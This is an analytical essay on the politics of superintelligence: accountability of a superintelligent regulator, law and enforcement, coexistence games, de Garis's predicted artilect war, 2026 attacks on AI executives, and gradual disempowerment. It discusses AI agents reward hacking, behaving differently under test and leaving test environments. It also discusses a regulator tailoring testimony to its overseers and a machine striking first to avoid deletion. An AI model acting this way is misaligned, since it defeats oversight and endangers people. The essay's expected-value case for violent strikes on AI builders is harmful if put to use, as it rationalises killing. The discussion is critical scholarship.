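A system with one machine in a central role is not resilient, because that machine is a single point of failure. The obvious remedy is to have several machines that check each other.

Corrigibility is harder to classify. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military emergency, and he resigned after sixteen days. His term was limited to six months, he had a reputation to protect, and other Romans could have made trouble for him. A superintelligence would have to accept correction either because it wanted to, which would mean somebody had solved the alignment problem, or because of constraints that hold however clever it is, which nobody has demonstrated. A machine that couldn't escape its constraints would not be the superintelligence in the example. Rost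 does leave open that a superintelligence might accept correction for its own reasons, having concluded that it governs better when people trust it.

### A central bank and a superintelligent regulator

An institution is accountable when people can see what it does, it has to answer for its decisions, and someone can impose consequences. Suppose a central bank has to keep inflation at 2 per cent and inflation reaches 6. A parliamentary committee summons the governor, who blames energy prices. The committee's own economists compare the bank's forecasts with other forecasters' and find that the bank reacted late. The government then declines to reappoint the governor. The hearing still works if the bank's published minutes are vague, and the government can still choose someone else if the hearing is a formality.

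Suppose a superintelligent regulator is responsible for financial stability, and three large banks fail. The regulator tells a parliamentary committee that twelve would have failed without it. The committee can count the failures but can't independently work out what would have happened otherwise, because the regulator's interventions have changed the whole market. The testimony is convincing, but it would be equally convincing if the regulator had designed it only to satisfy the committee. Parliament could threaten to replace the regulator, but it can't tell whether the regulator deserves to be replaced. Rost observes that the machine may even be the only one able to say whether the measures people use to judge it are good.

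All three parts have failed together because each needed overseers who could judge the regulator's performance for themselves. Rost finds the same dependence across the larger framework, where people who can no longer judge the machine for themselves lose legitimacy, accountability and non-domination together. Legitimacy requires that people can assess the machine's reasons, accountability that they can assess its results, and non-domination that they can tell which of its decisions to contest.

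Several checks catch more abuses if they fail independently. In a hypothetical case where each of three checks misses one serious abuse in five, all three miss the same abuse 0.8 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always fail together. In the second case, adding a fourth check of the same kind does nothing.

One objection is that the result follows from how Rost set up the problem, since a test drawn from democratic theory will naturally fail a ruler whom voters can't understand. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the framework, so not everything fails. That is fair, although an institution can fail outright by missing a single condition, and Rost concedes that existing ones don't meet all six perfectly either. The objection weakens the count of four failures out of six more than it weakens the finding that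 the checks fail together.

A more serious difficulty is that most voters can't evaluate a central bank today. They depend on a few thousand economists who can, some of whom work for the opposition. So most citizens may not need to match their rulers' intelligence, as long as somebody independent can check the rulers and the public has some way of knowing whom to believe. Other AI systems might be able to check a superintelligent regulator. Rost analyses only a single machine, and acknowledges that several with different objectives could change the results, particularly for resilience and non-domination. The main question is then whether those systems would remain independent of each other.

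### What law presumes

Governments usually deal with dangerous conduct by making laws against it, but licensing, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability", as Chesterman writes in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026). Withdrawing a licence makes a difference only if someone can stop the unlicensed activity. A superintelligence might foresee and block every attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the officials in charge. Chesterman thinks people would then have to ask whether the human legal order was still sovereign.

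*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) traces the difficulty to the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's influential theory that laws are a sovereign's commands, backed by the ability and the will to punish. Courts could in principle confiscate an AI agent's assets, ban it from certain activities, modify it or destroy it. But Kolt argues that developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them money, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. Fines work on companies because companies want money, but an agent with a thousand copies might be indifferent to losing one.

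Austin defined the sovereign as someone whom most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. If most people habitually obeyed a superintelligence that habitually obeyed no one, it would be their sovereign by this definition, regardless of the constitution.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Austin had overlooked that most people use the law as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct, rather than treating it as a list of threats. Hart called this the internal point of view. Kolt finds it more promising for AI, because an agent with this attitude would obey when nobody was watching and would respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. The security expert Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI all the world's financial data and regulations and telling it to make as much money as it legally could. It would find loopholes, some too far beyond human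 understanding for anyone to notice. Threats of punishment can't stop an AI from using loopholes nobody notices, but an agent that respected the law's purpose might decline to use them.

Kolt says such an agent would be hard to produce. Telling current agents to obey the law improves their conduct in some cases, but agents also engage in reward hacking, and they often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers would have trouble distinguishing an agent that felt bound by the law from one that only acted that way under observation. Even a perfectly conscientious superintelligence would obey human law only because of its own attitude to the law, so Sparrow would still regard people as its pets.

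Machines may also come to make the law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a ChatGPT-written law about water meters. Kolt expects AI agents to draft, interpret and enforce much more of the law, and worries that they could change rules faster than people can learn them, or demand precautions that no human could take. Rules that adapted to each case in real time would not be general or public, so Kolt would call them arbitrary power rather than law. Machines could also detect every minor offence. At present people can break an unjust law in protest, or challenge it before the police act against them, partly because enforcement is patchy.

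If machines wrote the laws, they might also decide who had rights. Chesterman describes lawsuits in which lawyers asked American courts to treat two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as legal persons. The courts accepted that chimpanzees are intelligent but refused, reasoning that rights come with duties to society. Critics pointed out that babies have no such duties either. Chesterman opposes legal personhood for today's AI systems, but he suggests that the question may eventually become whether AI systems will recognise us.

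Roman slaves show how much a person can have without any rights. A slave could run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, and some grew rich, but the fund belonged to the master, who could take it back. Chesterman notes, with little enthusiasm, that some writers have proposed the *peculium* as a model for AI systems that trade on their owners' behalf. People under a kind superintelligence might hold houses and companies on similar terms.

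### Coexistence between vulnerable parties

Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher in Chile, rejects the choice between controlling the machines and submitting to them. He regards superintelligence as a political problem, in which different kinds of intelligent agents must find a way to live together while each can still hurt the other. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) says that Bostrom, Russell and others have concentrated on machines that pursue a badly chosen objective and neglected machines that deliberately attack people because they see people as a threat. Such a conflict could turn into all-out war, so efforts to control AI could cause the catastrophe they are supposed to prevent.

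A simple game shows how peace between people and the machine can depend on trust. Each side either holds back or strikes first. Suppose peace is worth 4 to the machine, striking while people hold back is worth 3, mutual war is worth 1, and holding back while people strike is worth 0. If the machine thinks people will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from striking. It therefore holds back if *p* is at least one half.

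Now suppose people insist on being able to rewrite or delete the machine at any time, so that peace is worth only 2 to it. Holding back yields 2*p*, which is always less than the 2*p* + 1 from striking first, so the machine strikes first however much it trusts people. If people's position is similar, this has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how tighter control can make trust insufficient to prevent conflict.

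Totschnig also doubts that designers can avoid the problem by giving the machine the right goal at the start. The commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains his argument, made elsewhere, that a fully autonomous agent could change its goals, guided by its values and its understanding of what the goals mean. If so, the machine in Sparrow's hard case, which never wants anything but to serve us, would not be fully autonomous. Totschnig's argument conflicts with Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, according to which almost any agent has a reason to protect its current goal.

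Coexistence would be better than being pets in one respect, because two parties that can each hurt the other don't have to rely on the other's kindness. Kolt reports that legal scholars have proposed a similar arrangement, in which AI agents could make contracts and own property so that both sides gain from trade and have less reason to fight. Kolt worries that agents could use these rights to shape the law in their own favour, as corporations have.

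The main difficulty is that mutual vulnerability may not last. A machine that can copy itself, earn money and design better machines could keep the peace until people were no longer able to hurt it. People would have given up control in return for a balance of power that was shifting against them, and after that they would be pets at best. Totschnig's advice therefore fits a period in which machines are powerful enough to resist people but still need them to make chips and run power stations. It also depends on the machine caring about its own survival. A machine that would accept shutdown has no reason to attack people who try to switch it off, so control is safer than diplomacy in that case.

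### Accepting a machine ruler

Some people think a machine ruler might be worth having. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people should submit to a sovereign they can't remove, because life without one would be worse. A modern version of the argument begins with technologies, such as engineered viruses, that could let small groups kill enormous numbers of people. Governments might respond by watching everyone. But the same technologies would help small groups evade or defeat governments, so mass surveillance might take away people's privacy and still fail. On this view, only a friendly superintelligence would be strong enough to keep the peace. *Will we need a machine overlord after all?* (Rendall 2024, *Metascience*) takes up the question.

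Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a similar danger. Superintelligence might lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that was cheap and easy to build, and stopping people from building it could require extreme surveillance and cooperation worldwide. They suggest improving international institutions, and also consider favouring paths of AI development that would give some actor, not necessarily a machine, a decisive strategic advantage that it could use to stabilise the world if necessary.

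If 10,000 groups could build such a device, and each had a one in a million chance of using it in a given year, the annual risk would be about 1 per cent. Over a century, the chance of at least one use would be about 63 per cent. Anyone who accepted these figures could reasonably give up a good deal of freedom to reduce the risk. But if the machine ruler itself had a 1 per cent chance each year of turning against people, they would have given up their freedom and be no safer.

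The danger that someone will build a doomsday device also does not justify letting a machine set taxes or run schools. To stop such a device being built, someone has to detect the attempt and intervene in time. A treaty organisation with good AI tools might manage that, as might a machine with the limited mandate that Rost describes. However, Rost's account of how such mandates grow applies especially to an emergency force with access to everybody's laboratories.

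Being ruled by a superintelligence could offer more than safety. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might free people from ageing, letting some of those alive now live far longer than anyone ever has. A person with an incurable illness might think it strange to refuse that for the sake of Pettit's theory of liberty. The economist Jakub Growiec thinks political arrangements matter less than people suppose. In *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), he argues that technology determines the long-run course of civilisation more than anything else, and that battles and changes of government are mostly superficial. He adds that technology sets the options but doesn't force anyone to take a particular one. If he is right, people can still decide whether to accept a machine ruler, though perhaps not for long once such a machine exists.

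Consent would help to justify the arrangement only up to a point. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later use of it. A referendum that put a superintelligence permanently in charge would give up freedom in the same way, and would also bind people who had not yet been born. Regular votes on whether to keep the machine would answer Mill's objection if the machine would step down after losing one and hadn't already determined how people would vote. Sparrow allows that we might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pet, but he thinks people should regard that prospect as a threat, whatever the machine offers in return.

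## De Garis's prediction of a war over whether to build superintelligence

Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who worked on artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, expected a war between people who would accept a machine ruler and people who would do almost anything to prevent one. In 1989 he wrote that the main question of world politics in the twenty-first century would be whether humans or "artilects" should be the dominant species. He coined the word, short for "artificial intellects", to mean machines of godlike intelligence. He later ranked this question alongside that of who should own capital, which he thought had divided the twentieth century into capitalists and communists.

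The comparisons with gorillas, ants, conquered peoples and pets describe machines taking power from people, whereas de Garis forecasts people killing each other over what machines might do. The war could therefore happen even if the machines would have been harmless or impossible to build, as long as enough people on both sides believed otherwise.

### Mosquitoes and cattle

De Garis observed in 1989 that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms and never question their power of life and death over creatures so far beneath them. In *The Artilect War* (2001), a book draft, he added that someone who swats a mosquito doesn't stop to think that no twentieth-century engineer could have built one.

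De Garis argues that nobody could be sure beforehand how superintelligent machines would treat people. They might kill people deliberately, as people kill mosquitoes because they are a nuisance and cattle because they are useful. They might also kill through indifference, as in Hawking's story, where ants drown because they live in the wrong valley. De Garis thinks the machines might just as well lose interest in Earth and leave for the stars. He expected artilects to keep redesigning themselves by trial and error, so a machine that began with sympathy for people might later lose it.

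Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests the opposite, since it gives almost any agent a reason to protect its present goals. But de Garis's political argument requires only that there be doubt. Some people would find any risk of extermination unacceptable, while others would accept it for the sake of what the machines could become. More information about the machines would not settle the dispute, because the two groups could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to take it.

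### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis calls people who want to build artilects Cosmists, because they take a cosmic view. A human life lasts about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains perhaps a trillion trillion stars, and Cosmists want something on Earth to match that scale. For people who reject traditional religion, building a god could be a substitute. Cosmists also regard artilects as the next step in evolution, and de Garis expects the more fanatical among them to value one artilect above trillions of human beings.

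De Garis calls the opponents Terrans, from the Latin for earth. Their main reason is survival, but his 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, lists others. They would be horrified to see their children turn into something alien. They would also argue that nobody can predict the behavior of machines too complex for their builders to understand, and that Cosmists are selfish because they risk everyone's lives as well as their own.

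Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding artificial parts to their brains. Some of them hope this will prevent the conflict, since humans would have no one left to fear if they all became artilects. De Garis finds this naive because it would work only if everybody changed at the same speed. By his estimate, an implant the size of a grain of sugar could outperform the rest of the brain by so much that the person would be an artilect in human disguise. He expects Terrans to hate such people about as much as they hate the machines, and to become more paranoid because they couldn't easily tell them from ordinary humans.

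Two of the Cosmist arguments in the 2008 paper are really forces that would drive development whatever people believed. One is money, because the artificial-brain industry would become the largest in the world. The other is rivalry between the United States and China, whose defence ministries could not let each other get ahead in robot soldiers.

In 2001, De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He said that he lay awake worrying about the consequences of his work, but he continued it. He thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if humanity never built artilects, and compared that choice to stopping evolution three billion years ago to protect the bacteria.

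### From household robots to war

The 2008 paper sets out the road to war in stages:

1. Nanotechnology gives neuroscientists the tools to work out how brains produce intelligence, and engineers copy what they find.
2. Companies sell household robots that get smarter every year.
3. As the robots approach human intelligence, the public takes up the debate, and Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties form.
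4. Terrans assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn or sabotage robot factories.
5. Terrans seize the world government, which de Garis expects to exist by mid-century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million.
6. The Cosmists, who have seen this coming, strike back, and the war kills billions.

The book draft describes a different scenario, in which an accident with an intelligent machine, such as a household robot poisoning its owners, turns the public against further progress. The United Nations then tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. A country whose economy depends on robots might refuse to comply for fear of losing sales to its neighbours, but every government eventually adopts the ban. To enforce it, democracies spy on researchers in their homes and become more like police states. The remaining Cosmists, disguised as a mining company or a religious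 order, set up a colony on an asteroid and develop a weapon to deter Earth from attacking.

In the first version the Terrans need a coup to take power, while in the second they win politically and the war starts because a small minority will not accept defeat. De Garis calls the second version speculation and says the details hardly matter, because many routes lead to the same war. That would be true if the routes were independent, but both require Terrans willing to kill in large numbers and Cosmists strong enough to kill billions in return.

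The computer scientist Hal Finney pointed out in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) that the roboticist Hans Moravec also imagined machines in space and people on Earth, but thought this separation would bring stability, at least for a time.

### The closing window

De Garis's Terrans strike first because they expect to lose the ability to strike at all. Once artilects exist, no human army could defeat them, so anyone who means to prevent them has to act while the builders are still human. The reasoning is easier to examine as an inequality. Let N be the number of people alive, p the probability that artilects would kill everyone if the Cosmists built them, q the probability that a strike would prevent this for good, and D the number of deaths from the strike and any retaliation. The strike saves more lives than it costs if

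q · p · N > D.

If N is 8 billion, p is 1 per cent and q is one half, the left side is 40 million. A Terran who expected the strike to kill 5 million people would therefore think it worthwhile. This is de Garis's claim that Terrans would sacrifice a few million Cosmists to save billions of human beings.

As the Cosmists arm themselves and spread out, q falls and D rises. If q drops to one tenth in ten years and D reaches a billion, the left side is 8 million and the strike no longer makes sense. A Terran who expects this has a reason to attack now, before the danger is certain. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they have a reason to arm sooner, which shortens the time in which a strike makes sense.

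But by the same inequality, the Terrans also have a reason to hold back, and de Garis pays too little attention to it. He expects the Cosmists to be ready and the war to kill billions. If D is 4 billion and q is one half, even a Terran who was certain that artilects would kill everyone would expect the war to kill as many people as it saved. The prospect of such a war ought to deter both sides, as the prospect of nuclear war deterred the United States and the Soviet Union. The book draft itself compares the stand-off between Earth and the asteroid to the nuclear balance of terror, which held, although several accidents nearly upset it.

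Someone who also counts future generations could reply that extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths, so even a war on this scale might be worth fighting. De Garis's Terrans do talk about the survival of the species. But a war with such powerful weapons might also end the species. The inequality also leaves out every moral objection to killing people for what their work might lead to. And it treats p as fixed, although waiting could show that the machines are safe or that nobody can build them.

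Terrans would also have less reason to strike early if inspectors could reliably detect anyone building an artilect, because they would still be able to act later. De Garis feared that Cosmists could work in their basements. In 2026 the most capable systems need enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide, though better algorithms could reduce that need.

### The death toll

De Garis bases his predicted death toll on a graph with four points. The Napoleonic Wars killed 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second World War between 50 and 100 million. The fourth point is the artilect war he predicts for late this century, which would kill billions.

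The arithmetic works if one accepts the data points on de Garis's graph. If deaths rose from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, they doubled about every 21 years, and at that rate a major war in 2090 would kill about 9 billion people, nearly everyone. But historians usually put the deaths from the Napoleonic Wars at several million. Starting from 5 million, the same method gives about 1.5 billion. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed 20 million people or more between 1850 and 1864. With that included, the worst wars got no deadlier between the 1860s and 1918. The omission matters because the Taiping Rebellion was a civil war fought over beliefs, so it resembles de Garis's artilect war more than the wars he chose do.

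The original curve also predicts that a major war today would kill about a billion people. No war since 1945 has come close. De Garis could answer that the great powers have not fought each other in that time, so the curve remains untested.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset looked for trends in a much larger set of wars in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). According to Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, his data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and count only deaths in battle. The sizes of these wars roughly follow a power law, in which very large wars are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A war ten times as deadly is a little under a third as common. With such a distribution, a few decades can contain two enormous wars and the next few decades none, even if the underlying causes stay the same. Clauset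 found that both the violence of the early twentieth century and the long peace since 1945 fit a process with no trend. De Garis may therefore have extrapolated from chance fluctuations. The long peace doesn't establish that war is dying out either, since it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out statistically.

Clauset's model allows for a war with a billion battle deaths. The median wait for one is about 1,300 years, or roughly a 5 per cent chance per century if the risk is constant. The estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the data, to a war with about 60 times as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

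A better reason to take de Garis's figure seriously is that governments already own weapons that could cause deaths on this scale. A full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill billions, mostly through famine. This shows how bad an artilect war could be, but not how likely it is.

### The machines

De Garis expected engineers to store one bit of information on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held object has about 10²⁴ atoms, and if each could switch in a millionth of a billionth of a second, the object would process about 10³⁹ bits per second. The 2008 paper rounds this up to 10⁴⁰. For the brain, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals per second, which gives 10¹⁶. He divided the object's rate by the brain's to claim that artilects would be around a trillion trillion times above the human level.

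Researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory, at a few degrees above absolute zero. A commercial two-terabyte memory card still uses roughly 300 million atoms per bit. The ratio also compares switching speeds, not intelligence. De Garis noted in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain but were nowhere near as intelligent as a person.

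De Garis was much too optimistic about hardware, but AI arrived sooner than he expected in 2001. He thought then that near-human intelligence would take decades and that machines would not escape human control for another 50 years or so. His 1989 guess of 20 to 50 years for brain-like machines looks better now. He thought engineers would first have to understand the brain, one piece at a time, with the help of molecular robots, but they didn't need to. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on chips that don't store data on single atoms, and neuroscientists still can't explain how a mathematician's brain would have solved it.

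De Garis correctly expected engineers to build intelligent machines without understanding the result. He thought they would vary the machines, test them and keep whatever worked. Modern developers adjust networks by a more efficient mathematical procedure, but they too select for performance and often can't explain how a network achieves it. De Garis predicted that Terrans would make this lack of understanding one of their main arguments, and that they would call even testing such machines dangerous, because a machine might get out of control during the test. In 2026 AI agents did leave their test environments, though without the sudden leap in intelligence that he had in mind.

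### An even split?

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience whether humanity should risk being wiped out to build artilects. He had expected about one in ten to say yes. The vote usually fell between 60–40 and 40–60, and he concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

Chance would produce about that much variation in audiences of a hundred people drawn from an evenly divided population. But his audiences had chosen to attend a lecture on artificial brains, and had just listened for about an hour to a man who found the prospect both magnificent and terrifying. Opinion polls of the general public have found much less enthusiasm for superintelligence. De Garis guessed that most people would side with the Terrans when they had to choose, because fear is a powerful emotion.

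If he was right about that, a war looks less likely, because a large Terran majority in a democracy can pass laws instead of staging a coup. The danger would then come from small groups, either Cosmists who would not obey the law or Terrans who thought the law was coming too late.

### Politics and violence in 2025 and 2026

No large party in any democracy has formed around whether to build superintelligence. In the United States, disagreement about AI has mostly been within the two main parties more than between them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, and that October people on the left and the right signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Technology investors have set up campaign funds to back candidates who favour light regulation, and opponents have set up their own.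 But the candidates mostly argue about jobs, children, electricity prices and who should make the rules, and few voters have to choose between a candidate who wants to build superintelligence (a Cosmist, in de Garis's terms) and one who opposes building it (a Terran).

Violence began before the parties had formed. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused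 of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and that his lawyer said in July he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack.

Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and told a guard that one of Anthropic's executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. He left without violence and was not arrested. In a Wall Street Journal report, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) describe this and other threats against employees of both companies, and say that executives across the industry are reconsidering their personal security. De Garis had predicted in 2001 that leading AI researchers would need bodyguards.

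Not every threat is a sign of a Terran movement. In December 2026, police in South Korea raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would blow up the company's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers annoyed him (AFP, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, 2026). Some opponents also break the law without hurting anyone, such as the protester who went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors (IBTimes UK, *'Regain Your Humanity'*, 2026).

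The alleged motive for the attack on Altman's home fits de Garis's forecast quite well, but the response of organised opponents does not, because he expected Terrans to organise for a first strike. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, condemned the attack within hours. PauseAI, a protest group, said that the suspect had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on its online forum over about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. These organisations want governments to restrict AI, and violence makes that harder by letting their opponents portray them as dangerous.

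Attacks by individuals also make no sense under the inequality. If someone killed the head of an AI company, the board would appoint another and its rivals would carry on, so q would be close to zero. Desperate people may not reason this way. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) quotes experts who warn that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. People who hear every week that time is running out may conclude that they have to act now, even if nothing they could do would help.

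Two earlier campaigns of violence against technology reached the fourth stage of de Garis's sequence, assassination and sabotage, but neither led to civil war. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines and murdered a mill owner, and the government sent about 12,000 troops against them. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, who wanted to bring down industrial society, killed three people with bombs and injured others, including the computer scientist David Gelernter. The Luddites had wide local support, but the army was against them, and Kaczynski had almost no supporters. For a war to break out over AI, armed forces would have to split over the issue, or whole states would have to take opposite sides.

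### People who welcome machine successors

Cosmists exist, and some are prominent. Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and inherit the future. Richard Sutton said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from reward. The founding texts of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible, declare no particular loyalty to biological life. Many people who have since adopted the label want only faster growth and fewer rules.

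In an interview for Vice's *How AI Kills With Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis said, "We have racism now, but wait till you see species-ism." The accusation has already come up in Silicon Valley. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist at a party for worrying that machines might replace people. Musk later co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly so that people could keep up with AI. He therefore somewhat resembles de Garis's Cyborgs, though he shares the Terrans' fears.

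Nobody on this list has called for killing anyone, and most of them expect machines to take over gradually and peacefully. They are also a small minority among the people who build AI. De Garis's scheme leaves out the largest group, who want to build superintelligence and believe they can make it safe. He considered this hopeless because he thought no true artilect would stay obedient, so he reduced the question to whether people should build artilects. Most of the dispute is about how to build them, how fast, and under whose supervision, which leaves room for compromises that a yes-or-no question rules out. The same person can also hold Cosmist ambitions and Terran fears, as de Garis did. Altman wrote a few hours after the attack on his home that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and OpenAI has kept building more capable systems since.

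## Gradual disempowerment: governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a war, a coup or an AI disobeying orders. Companies and governments would replace people with AI, one job at a time, because it was cheaper or better, until these institutions had little reason to care what people wanted. De Garis, by contrast, expected people to fight over superintelligence because they would see it coming.

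By historical standards, many governments and markets serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and markets also depend on human work and thought, so they break down if too many people are starving, ill or unwilling to take part. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, including dictatorships, whose rulers needed guards.

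This argument requires less capable machines than the others do. They needn't be superintelligent, as long as they do most jobs better or more cheaply than people. The hard part is explaining why people who could still vote, and could see what was happening, would fail to reverse it.

### Workers, audiences and soldiers

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and they can pay for it because they earn money from their own work. If machines did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the machines.

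Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. Employers also pay social-security contributions for people but not for software. Expecting automation adds to the pressure too, since a student who thinks AI will soon do all translation won't spend five years learning to translate, which leaves employers with fewer good translators to hire.

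People might not be able to tell from their wages that AI is replacing them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

People could end up rich but unimportant, living well on investments or a basic income while most of the economy serves other ends. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people can't afford necessities, although entertainment may cost almost nothing. In the comparison with ants, the farmer lost the farm when the machine became stronger than the courts. Here the courts still work, but a tenant farmer loses the land because a data centre can pay more rent.

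Culture also depends on people, because beliefs and customs have always needed human followers. Those that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to two or three. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed most of what circulated, a belief could spread without human followers, and the harm it did to people would no longer limit it.

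Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, an erratic persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating. The case is evidence that AI output can feed back into AI training. The claim that culture could stop needing people goes much further, and it is the most speculative part of the argument.

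The argument about states has more historical support, because people have sometimes won rights when their rulers needed them. In 1918, near the end of a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this kind of dependence was a key reason states became more responsive.

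Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting nearby did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated police would not hold back because they had relatives in the crowd, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it formed. Even governments that don't plan to oppress anyone have reasons to want such systems, which are cheaper than officials, don't take bribes, and may be necessary to keep up with a rival state.

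### How one decline speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not correct each other as people usually expect, because influence between them can run in any direction. A government can regulate a harmful industry, but the industry can also influence the government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway legislators and public opinion. AI companies that earned much of a country's income could do the same to weaken the rules on replacing workers, and would then earn more.

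Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, people can afford food, but they now depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them. If officials protect people from AI propaganda by deciding what may circulate, they gain control over what voters know. Giving voters more direct power also gives more influence over the state to whoever can manipulate them.

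Most of the people involved would be acting reasonably. An employer who refused to automate would probably go bankrupt without saving many jobs. A country that refused might fall behind its neighbours, so the richest and best-armed countries could be those whose citizens mattered least.

### A budget that stops depending on wages

An example with invented numbers shows how a government's incentive to support its citizens could change. The government spends 20 units a year on schools and clinics, and without them its revenue from taxing people's work would fall by 40 per cent. Over some decades, AI companies take over most of the economy and the government taxes them, so it has less financial reason to fund schools and clinics.

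| Invented figures | Now | Halfway | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Revenue from AI companies | 20 | 100 | 190 |
| Share of revenue from people's work | 80% | 33% | 5% |
| Revenue lost by closing schools and clinics | 32 | 20 | 4 |
| Net effect of closing them on the budget | −12 | 0 | +16 |
| Share of annual revenue lost in a one-month general strike | 6.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

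A government that cared only about money would keep the schools and clinics open as long as

g · L > c,

where L is revenue from people's work, g is the fraction of it that depends on the schools and clinics, and c is what they cost. With these figures, that means as long as L is above 50. The strike also loses its force, because the government would hardly notice a month without its workers' taxes.

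But the later government is twice as rich and could keep the schools open for a tenth of its budget. It has lost a financial reason to do so, but it may have others, such as the next election or fear of a revolt. Countries that depend on oil revenue show how governments behave when they have money that their citizens didn't earn.

### What happened in oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine predict that AI will put most governments in a similar position. They compare advanced AI to oil because it takes enormous capital to produce and only a few companies and states are likely to control it. In 2022, taxes on companies made up about 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country, while oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi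 Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to resemble Saudi Arabia's.

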